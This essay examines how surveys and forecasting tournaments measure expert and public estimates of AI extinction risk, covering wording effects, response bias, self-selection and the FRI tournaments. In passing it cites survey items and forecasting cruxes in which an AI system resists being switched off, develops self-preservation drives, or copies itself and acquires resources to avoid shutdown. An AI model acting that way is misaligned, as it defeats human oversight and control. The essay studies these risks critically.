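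The comparison shows that these medians are not consistent enough for arithmetic, such as subtracting one from the other to estimate the risk from causes besides loss of control. It does not show that researchers exaggerate the risk, because either the 5% could be too low or the 10% too high.

AI Impacts reasonably responds to complaints about wording by pointing out that all four versions had similar medians. It also argues that people who see a 5 percent chance within 100 years must see at least a 5 percent chance over all time. This is valid, but the loss-of-control answers show that the groups' medians aren't always logically consistent. The time limit did move answers in the expected direction, with 41 percent of respondents giving at least a 10 percent chance with the limit and 47 percent without it. That gap is slightly larger than random variation would usually produce.

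### Two dates for nearly the same event

Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI would reach human level. The AI Impacts forecast of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence is about machines that can do every task. When the team asked in 2023 about every occupation instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the forecasts are 69 years apart. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

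Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason. They point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations had first made forecasts for four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have led them to choose a later date for all occupations. Some respondents may also think that a job involves more than its separate tasks, in which case the two questions are about different events.

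As a third method, the team asked researchers how far their own area had advanced towards human level since they began working in it, and extended that rate into the future. The median result was 19 years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations.

The format of the answer matters too. Half the respondents saw three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half saw three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and gave a number of years for each. Answers in the first format put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and answers in the second put it 17 years away. To get a single forecast, the team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged all the curves, so the well-known date of 2047 combines two quite different sets of answers.

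*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey round, reports that question format affected answers to all the forecasting questions and that earlier research gave no clear guidance on which format was more accurate. Grace and colleagues accept that such large effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of any single answer.

These results show that wording alone could make a date from one question wrong by decades. Changes over time are more reliable, provided the wording stays the same. In 2023, researchers expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than they had in 2022. Even the question format that produces later dates put it 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

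### Two percent or one in 30 million

The extinction questions in the AI Impacts survey differ in wording, but respondents answer all of them with a probability in percent. If that format distorts the answers, it could distort all of them, so agreement among the answers would not show that they are accurate.

Karger and colleagues (2023), at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), found a very large effect of this kind. Alongside a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, they surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. The median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5 percent from any cause and 2 percent from AI.

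In a follow-up, people from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. They then gave their estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%, or 1 in 50.

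The follow-up changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot show which mattered more. It also does not show that the lower figure is more accurate. Taken literally, the lower figure means that extinction from AI this century is a third as likely as a particular baby becoming president. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent is over 100,000 times higher. But they answered in percentages, so the format may have raised their estimates too.

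According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), percentages become awkward below 1 percent because they need decimals, but the "1 in X" format makes risks hard to compare. Some readers think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number.

The public's estimates of tiny risks can also differ between groups asked the same question. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two samples of over 200 people each who answered an identical question from a researcher named Greenberg. One median was 1 percent and the other was 0.00001 percent. In a different study, the lowest available answer was 1 percent, labeled "No chance, almost no chance", so anyone who thought the risk was one in a million had to choose an answer at least 10,000 times higher than their own estimate.

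Karger's result is therefore strong evidence that most people have no settled number in mind for a risk like this. It is weaker evidence about AI researchers, because the follow-up did not include them. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, but think technical training may reduce it.

AI Impacts doubts that respondents who wrote "5 percent" meant something tiny. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001 percent and wants to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or more, and it would be strange if they all meant tiny probabilities. AI Impacts accepts that some answers of 0 and 1 percent probably do represent much smaller numbers, but correcting them would not change the median.

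This is a convincing reply to the idea that respondents rounded badly, but less so if they had no number in mind until they saw the question. In that case, a scale from 0 to 100 might lead them to choose 5 percent to mean "unlikely", and a list of rare events might lead them to choose one in a million.

AI Impacts responds that if thinking about rare events led people to much lower estimates, those who had thought most about advanced AI should give lower numbers. In the survey, they gave similar or somewhat higher ones. But worried people are more likely to spend time thinking about the subject, so this comparison is not conclusive. AI Impacts also says that it knows of only one study that found such an extreme effect, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable.

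Karger is cautious about both sets of numbers. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. Most of the evidence on good forecasting comes from questions where the right answer is between 20 and 80 percent.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

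A survey can also mislead when researchers report the answers as if they had asked a different question. This happened in 2025 with FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts who make regular forecasts about AI. FRI described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which FRI first reported as a 23 percent chance that the scenario would happen.

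In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) compared this to an election. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning is not 55 percent but perhaps 70 or 90.

The blogger titotal worked through the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. In a simplified version of the example, an expert sees a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90 percent of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 20 percent to say so anyway. On average, she expects 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent, to say so. She should therefore answer 36, although she believes the chance of rapid progress is 23 percent.

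FRI corrected the wording by early December 2025, and its report now gives the 23 percent as a share of panellists. But the correction doesn't show how respondents understood the question, which ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it. Probably some respondents gave their own probability of rapid progress and others predicted how panellists would vote.

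FRI had a sensible reason for the design. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but FRI can check the forecasts' accuracy by counting the panel's votes. Karger also told titotal that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that one flawed question did not invalidate them. The episode shows why readers should look up the original question before quoting a percentage, even one from forecasting specialists. It is not evidence that experts expect either fast or slow progress.

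Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario included a good deal of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher, which might have influenced what respondents considered normal. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. To find out whether the scenarios affected the answers, FRI would have to give another group a different set.

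### What a well-built question would contain

A better survey would ask about extinction and disempowerment separately. AI Impacts combines them and concedes that it cannot tell how much of the reported probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. A better survey would also include a date, such as 2100, in each question and make clear whether respondents should assume that very advanced AI will exist.

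The definitions must be precise but short enough to follow. Karger said that FRI spent about six months on definitions for its tournament, because earlier writers had used "risk from AI" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction. The panel question shows what can go wrong with a long description. Testing the questions on a few people first would help. AI Impacts does this by asking test respondents to explain aloud what they think a question means, but this seems uncommon in surveys of the public. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers on public surveys about AI and found that 38 lacked feedback from participants at the design stage.

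Each respondent should estimate the total risk and then divide it among causes, such as loss of control and deliberate misuse, so that the estimate for one cause cannot exceed the total. Dietterich complained that respondents did not have to support their predictions, so the survey could also ask some of them for their reasons.

Respondents should be able to enter very small numbers, see their answer in more than one form, and then change it. Someone who types 5 percent, for example, would see "5 in 100, or 50,000 in a million." The survey could also show examples of rare and common events to a randomly chosen half of the respondents. If the median among AI researchers stayed near 5 percent in both groups, Karger's result would be a much weaker objection to the AI Impacts figures. If it fell to one in a million in the group that saw examples, it would be unreasonable to keep quoting 5 percent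 as what researchers believe.

The same people should also answer the UCL question about their greatest worry, preferably before any mention of extinction. Researchers could then count how many of those who name misinformation or job losses also put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten.

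## Who is asked and who answers

Even a well-built question will get different answers from different groups. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed planned attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, five times the AI Impacts figure. In March, people attending a talk about AI risk at Harvard University gave a median of about 50 percent before the speaker began.

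| Group | Date | Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | The probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5 percent | 16 percent |
| Leaders of the safety field | February 2026 | "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" | 59 | 25 percent | 34 percent |
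| Audience at Harvard, before the talk | March 2026 | The AI Impacts question, assuming that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention" | 89 | 40 to 60 percent band | 50.5 percent |

The questions differ in ways that could affect the answers. The one for safety leaders does not mention AI, so it also covers nuclear war and engineered diseases. It has a deadline, which should lower the answers, but it leaves out the word "severe", which may raise them. Several respondents said that people could lose power permanently without the future being bad, and one put the chance of extinction itself below 10 percent. The Harvard audience had to assume that nobody would restrain the companies, even if they expected governments to step in. They also chose from seven bands instead of writing a number. Both 2026 groups answered more than two years after the AI researchers.

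Wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since AI Impacts tried four versions of its question and the medians stayed between 5 and 10 percent. The Harvard survey also allows a comparison with identical wording, because it asked people whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 93 percent of the audience agreed before the talk, compared with 70 percent of 1,001 American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted between those dates, but probably not by enough to explain the difference between 40 and 93 percent.

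Who chose to attend affected the audience's estimates much more than the event did. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was already 34 points above the mean among AI researchers. After about an hour of talk, discussion and questions, it had risen by another 6 points, to 56.9 percent. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He also co-wrote the study, which gives him a stake in how people read it, but the study cites self-selection as a likely reason for the high estimates.

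Selection is just as clear among the safety leaders. Their lowest estimate was 5 percent, the same as the median among AI researchers, and their highest was 95 percent. The organisers warned that their sample probably leans towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve full-time work. Others in the field thought the sample was even narrower. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a single school of thought, which he guessed makes up about 30 percent of thinking on the subject. The 25 percent figure is useful evidence of what some influential people in AI safety believe, but an advocate who presents it as the view of "AI experts" is misusing it.

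### How to count a response rate

AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach on a list of published authors to take its surveys, whatever their opinions. But most don't reply, and those who do may differ from the rest.

Researchers calculate response rates in different ways. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but their analysis includes only 4.3 percent of those invited. Defending its own survey, AI Impacts puts the UCL rate at 4 percent and its own at 15 percent.

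That comparison is unfair to UCL because AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question and leaves out the 1,607 invitations that bounced. The table below gives figures for both surveys as percentages of all invitations sent.

| Stage | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3 percent) | 7,595 (7.6 percent) |
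| Finished it | 2,650 (13.2 percent) | 5,318 (5.3 percent) |

On this basis, AI Impacts did a little over twice as well as UCL, rather than almost four times as well. AI Impacts also notes that UCL discarded a fifth of its completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they kept only those whose respondents had clicked "yes" on the consent form. Whether someone clicked "yes" has no obvious connection with their opinions about AI.

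Money is probably one reason for the remaining difference. AI Impacts first offered $50 to one small group of researchers and nothing to another. The group offered money replied at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. UCL paid nothing. But payment doesn't guarantee a high response rate. The survey behind *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) offered the same amount to authors from leading machine-learning conferences, with a similarly neutral invitation, and got 582 researchers from 9,407 delivered emails, or 6 percent.

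AI Impacts' 15 percent response rate is good for a large survey of AI researchers, but low for surveys in general. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent, and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10 percent.

A higher response rate leaves less room for bias, but it doesn't show how much bias there is. It is unclear whether fuller participation brings in more sceptics. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues had a 20 percent response rate, and its median for extremely bad outcomes was only 2 percent. AI Impacts' 2016 survey also had a higher response rate than its 2023 one, but the median was 5 percent both times.

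### What the other 85 percent could change

One can calculate the possible error in the AI Impacts result without assuming anything about the people who did not answer. About 15 percent of researchers replied, and 58 percent of those gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Respondents who gave that answer therefore make up 8.7 percent of everyone AI Impacts reached (0.15 × 0.58 = 0.087).

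If none of the 85 percent who didn't respond are worried, the true share is 8.7 percent. If all of them are, it is 93.7 percent. The survey alone can't narrow this range.

The median for all the researchers is at least 5 percent only if at least half of them are worried. Worried respondents make up 8.7 percent of all the researchers, so worried non-respondents must make up at least another 41.3 percent. Non-respondents are 85 percent of the total, so at least 48.6 percent of them must be worried, compared with 58 percent of respondents.

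That is a fairly small margin. If exactly half of all the researchers were worried, and 17.4 percent of the worried half replied but only 12.7 percent of the other half did, the overall response rate would be 15 percent and 58 percent of the replies would come from worried people, as in the real survey. So worried researchers would only have to be about 1.4 times as likely to reply as unworried ones for an even split to look like a clear majority. If the true share of worried researchers were slightly below half, the median would drop from 5 percent to the next lower answer people tend to give, perhaps 2 or 3 percent.

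A larger response bias would change the results more. In a January 2024 discussion preserved in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. He was referring to the roughly 40 percent of respondents who saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similar. Suppose 180 of 1,000 researchers hold that opinion. If 30 percent of them reply and 10 percent of the other 820 do, the survey receives 54 worried answers and 82 others, so about 40 percent of respondents appear worried when the true share is 18 percent.

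Christiano thought a threefold effect was implausibly large for a survey presented as being about progress in AI, and that even a fall from 40 to 20 percent would be comparable to the survey's other sources of error. The second point is reasonable if the aim is to decide whether the risk deserves attention, because 18 percent of AI researchers would still be a lot of people. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to say what "most" researchers think.

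About 1,560 published AI researchers who answered the survey gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Non-response bias does not affect that count. AI Impacts says that one purpose of the survey was to test the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and these answers refute it.

### Evidence about the people who did not answer

AI Impacts thinks, for several reasons, that the real bias is much smaller than the worst case. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have based their decision to take part on the extinction questions. Some could have guessed that these would be asked, since the email named the organisers and linked to earlier surveys. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University, MIRI and AI Impacts, and some with no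 logo. Response rates before reminders were 8 to 9 percent whichever logos she used. She concedes that this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the email.

Few people quit the survey after starting it, and respondents answered almost all the questions they saw. If the extinction questions had annoyed many researchers, more would have quit when they reached them.

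Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. They could see up to three pages, and only the last mentioned extinction, so most of them probably left for other reasons. If all 492 had answered below 5 percent, the share answering 5 percent or more would have fallen from 58 to 49 percent. That assumption is extreme, but it again shows that the majority is close to 50 percent.

The team also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share of people who worked in industry was 61 percent as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66 percent as large. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as the average person on the list. People in Asia were less likely to reply.

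These differences affect the result only if the underrepresented groups have different opinions. Respondents in industry and academia had the same 5 percent median. Women gave less extreme answers in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of the list. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10 percent on the direct extinction questions, compared with 5 percent for those from Europe and North America, so fuller participation from Asia would probably have raised the result. These comparisons are reassuring about the traits the team could look up, but they can't rule out that, among people of the same sex, region and seniority, the worried ones were more likely to reply.

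AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who said "a little" or "very little", the median answer to the extinction questions was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample. People who have thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey to promote a view of it. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had thought about it "a great deal", which limits how many committed safety researchers the sample could contain.

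This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not create the 5 percent median, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of sceptics not taking part. Thomas Dietterich, who declined because of the questions' slant, has clearly thought about the subject, so comparing respondents who had thought about it a little with those who had thought about it a lot cannot show how his absence affected the survey.

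There is little evidence on how many people are like Dietterich. In 2024, AI Impacts added a link that let people explain why they were not taking part, but only twelve out of tens of thousands did so. Two of the twelve gave reasons connected with their opinions, such as not wanting the results to help campaigns to slow AI down. AI Impacts suggests that about 10 percent of non-respondents might have such motives, though it doubts the figure is that high. If 10 percent did, and all of them would have answered below 5 percent, the worried share among all researchers would be about 53 percent, assuming that other non-respondents resemble respondents. If the proportion were two in twelve, the worried share would be just under half, but twelve people are far too few to tell which proportion is closer to the truth.

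After their 2012–13 survey, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email to reply, but only three did. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected advanced AI later than respondents did, but three answers were unlikely to reveal such a difference, and the question was about dates, not extinction. One speaker at an AI conference had refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire", so complaints like Dietterich's are at least a decade old.

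Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her invitation, told Scientific American that people with less email to answer are more likely to reply, which skews the sample towards junior researchers. The lower response rate among highly cited researchers suggests she was right. The effect on the results is less clear. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59 percent were worried, about the same as in the full sample, compared with 48 percent of those who had spent at least 20 years in their field. This last group is probably small, since the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, but it is the only seniority group Grace and colleagues list in which a minority were worried.

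Mitchell also criticized the sampling frame. AI Impacts does not invite authors from the two main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, unless they also publish at one of its six venues, so a higher response rate would not fix the omission. UCL's broader list better represents everyone who researches the subject, but it is less representative of the people who build the technology.

The organisers' ties to the safety movement could affect who takes part as well as which questions are asked. Grace says that people in the AI safety community often know about the survey and are keen to take part, and a handful have written to check that their colleagues were invited. Someone who distrusts the movement may recognise the organisers' names and delete the email. In response to suspicions about its funders, AI Impacts says it spent around $100,000 on paying respondents, mainly to reduce bias, which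 would make little sense if it wanted a biased result. That is a fair answer to the charge of deliberate manipulation, but the organisers' reputation can still influence who replies, even if they behave perfectly.

The evidence makes a threefold bias look unlikely, but it cannot exclude a 1.4-fold bias. The sample also included critics. Tim van Erven took part and later regretted it, and more than half of respondents blamed people's concerns about AI largely on misunderstanding. It is safe to say that in 2023 at least a large minority of researchers at leading venues, and probably a majority, saw at least a 5 percent chance of disaster. A survey that paid a random sample of a few hundred researchers much more than $50, and followed up until most had replied, would answer the question better than another survey of 20,000. AI Impacts itself mentions higher payments as a way to measure the remaining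 bias.

### People choose their field

Even if everyone replied, a survey could still mislead, because people's opinions influence which profession they join. People who think AI may kill everyone have a strong reason to become safety researchers, while those who think the idea is silly rarely apply. Researchers who later come to think it is silly tend to leave.

Suppose that 1,000 computer science students hear the arguments about AI extinction risk, and 300 are convinced that the risk is serious. Ten percent of the convinced students go into safety research, and so do 2 percent of the rest. The new safety researchers would then include 30 who are convinced and 14 who are not, so 68 percent of them would believe the risk is serious. This would happen even if none of them learned anything about the danger after graduating.

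Selection also affects AI developers, in the opposite direction. If 20 percent of the convinced students and 40 percent of the others take jobs developing AI, only 18 percent of the developers will think the risk is serious. In the other expert group drawn from this made-up student body, two thirds are alarmed, although all the students heard the same arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions this selection effect as a possible reason why AI researchers' estimates are low. It also mentions that their estimates might be high because they know how hard the technical problems are.

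Opponents of regulation usually mention only that worried people are more likely to go into AI safety, and advocates usually mention only that unworried people are more likely to go into building AI. Both are right, so high estimates from safety leaders are weak evidence that studying the risk makes people worried, and low estimates from engineers are weak evidence that building AI reassures them. A smaller share of people with 20 years in the field are worried. This could be because they have seen earlier predictions fail or because worried people left, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which.

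People who change their minds are more informative. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton made their careers in AI long before they began to warn about it, so a prior fear of extinction cannot explain how they became experts. But newspapers give more coverage to a famous scientist who becomes frightened than to a safety researcher who stops being frightened and takes another job. Finding out which way opinions usually move would require surveying students before they choose a career and again years later, including those who have left AI.

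### Knowing the concepts

Some advocates instead say that many AI researchers are unworried because they have never studied the arguments. Field tested this in the survey of 111 experts. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the work. About 10 percent of those emailed replied.

More than three quarters of the experts thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but in Field's detailed results only 21 percent said they knew instrumental convergence, a theory about AI systems' sub-goals, well or fairly well. About another 16 percent knew a little about it. Field's abstract misleadingly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of the concept.

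The least concerned participants tended to be the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Among those unfamiliar with the term, 41 percent agreed.

Ignorance may explain some of the low concern, as Field suggests, because a person who has never considered why a machine might resist being switched off will assume that the switch will work. Alternatively, people who are already worried may be more likely to learn the concepts, since the terms come from a literature that mostly worried people write and read. Similarly, people who know the technical vocabulary of astrology are more likely to believe in it.

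The correlation may also come largely from a few people. Judging by Field's percentages, only about eight participants were safety researchers. They know these terms from their work, and they disagreed much more strongly than the other participants with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. If they scored about two points higher than the others on Field's five-point familiarity scale, then by a rough calculation they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, close to Field's −0.23. In that case, the survey would reveal very little about why ordinary AI researchers disagree with one another.

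A vocabulary test can also underestimate what people understand. Fifty-one percent of participants agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the central claim of instrumental convergence. Fewer than half as many said they knew that term well or fairly well.

Field's survey included an experiment relevant to whether unfamiliarity with the arguments explains low concern. Participants rated their agreement with the same statements before and after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three texts warned about advanced technology, including an essay on alignment by Stuart Russell. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for low concern, the warnings should have raised concern noticeably. Concern rose slightly, but the change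 was too small to distinguish from chance.

This is weak evidence against the idea that a little reading would change sceptical experts' minds. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, and each text took under five minutes. A course lasting several weeks might have a larger effect, but the researchers who signed up would probably be those already worried.

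## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

A survey respondent may think about human extinction for a minute, hears no counterarguments and loses nothing by being wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the "1 in X" experiment, also runs projects that try to fix these weaknesses. Participants, many of them superforecasters, get weeks or months to think, argue with people who disagree, and in some projects can win money for accurate forecasts on questions whose answers will become known.

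### What superforecasters are good at

The term "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting contest between teams run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that each year the team picked the most accurate 2 percent of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and had them work together the following year.

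A common way to score a forecast is to square its error. Someone who gives 80 percent to an event that happens is off by 0.2 and scores 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the error is 0.8 and the score is 0.64. Low scores are good, and a person who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25 every time. (The Good Judgment Project used the original version of this measure, the Brier score, which doubles all these numbers.)

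The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes superforecasters as having a record of accuracy "over short time horizons", which means up to about two years. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about the year 2100.

Skilled humans may not keep their lead even on short-range questions. FRI announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, according to de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported a similar result from a different contest. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin that could easily be due to chance, after winning clearly in spring 2025. An AI system's estimate of extinction risk would have the same weakness as a superforecaster's,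 because its record also comes from short-range questions.

### The 2022 tournament

FRI held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had 169 participants, probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. One summary reverses those two numbers, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a total of 170, split evenly. But Grace and colleagues report that 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI and extinction, so there must have been at least 88 of them. The experts came from several fields, including nuclear weapons and climate change. Only 14 specialised in biosecurity, so a median for one field's experts can be based on very few people.

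The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined an online group made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone argued and forecast again. Finally, participants saw what the other groups had written and could revise their forecasts once more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

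The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts on questions that would be settled by 2024 or 2030, and for arguments that persuaded others. They could not practically promise to pay people in 2100, so for some questions they also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest. The rationale is that someone who can predict what careful people will conclude has probably thought carefully too, but the method also rewards people who can predict the group's forecasts without thinking carefully about the question.

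The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Extinction meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The experts' figure is close to the 5 percent from the AI Impacts surveys, although that figure also includes permanent disempowerment.

For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports medians of 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts. These figures are easy to confuse with the ones for AI, and Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, gave them as the AI estimates when he spoke to Rodriguez and Harris. The two groups were proportionally closer on catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters put the chance of that by 2100 at 9 percent and experts at 20 percent.

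The superforecasters, like the experts, considered AI the most likely cause of extinction among those they assessed. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. An advocate can therefore accept the 0.38 percent estimate and still cite the superforecasters in favour of more spending on AI safety.

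### Four months without agreement

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and prizes for persuasion. They suggest that participants sought evidence for what they already believed, and that this is easier when a forecast is about the distant future and nobody will be embarrassed by the result. They point out that people who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were.

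This may be right, but an honest person could make the same forecasts. Someone who thinks that today's AI is harmless but that a much more capable successor would be deadly should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The explanation also applies to the superforecasters, who were just as hard to persuade.

Several participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, complained that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions and asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account. He met only a small fraction of the experts, and noticed none with substantial expertise in machine learning. He wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was hype, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another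 participant commented under FRI's announcement that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, by which time it was hard to remember what the discussion had been about.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. That alone is a good reason to suspect that a typical AI expert in 2022 would have said less than 3 percent. One reader of the announcement also noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and speculated that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

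### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to find out why the two camps disagreed. The project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to locate their disagreement. Eleven participants were sceptical of AI risk (nine superforecasters and two experts in the subject), and eleven were concerned about it (all experts in the subject). Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and people in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned participants.

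The question was about existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition would exclude a future in which machines governed billions of prosperous people, even if those people had little or no say in how they were governed.

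At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.10 percent and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

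FRI chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so neither 0.12 percent nor 20 percent measures expert opinion. The project is more useful for testing explanations of the disagreement, such as the idea that sceptics have never studied the arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well. Ignorance of the arguments therefore does not explain the low estimates of these eleven sceptics. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

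FRI also thought the two sides might disagree about the next few years. It asked them to look for "cruxes", meaning questions that events would mostly settle by 2030 and that would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance, but said that if it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. Allowing for how likely each side thought it was, FRI calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair from opposite sides by only 1.2 percentage points.

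The sceptics and the concerned disagreed mostly about what happens after 2030. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in at least 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probability was 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned). They disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

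These reflected more general differences in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for prediction. A survey question probably could not settle these differences.

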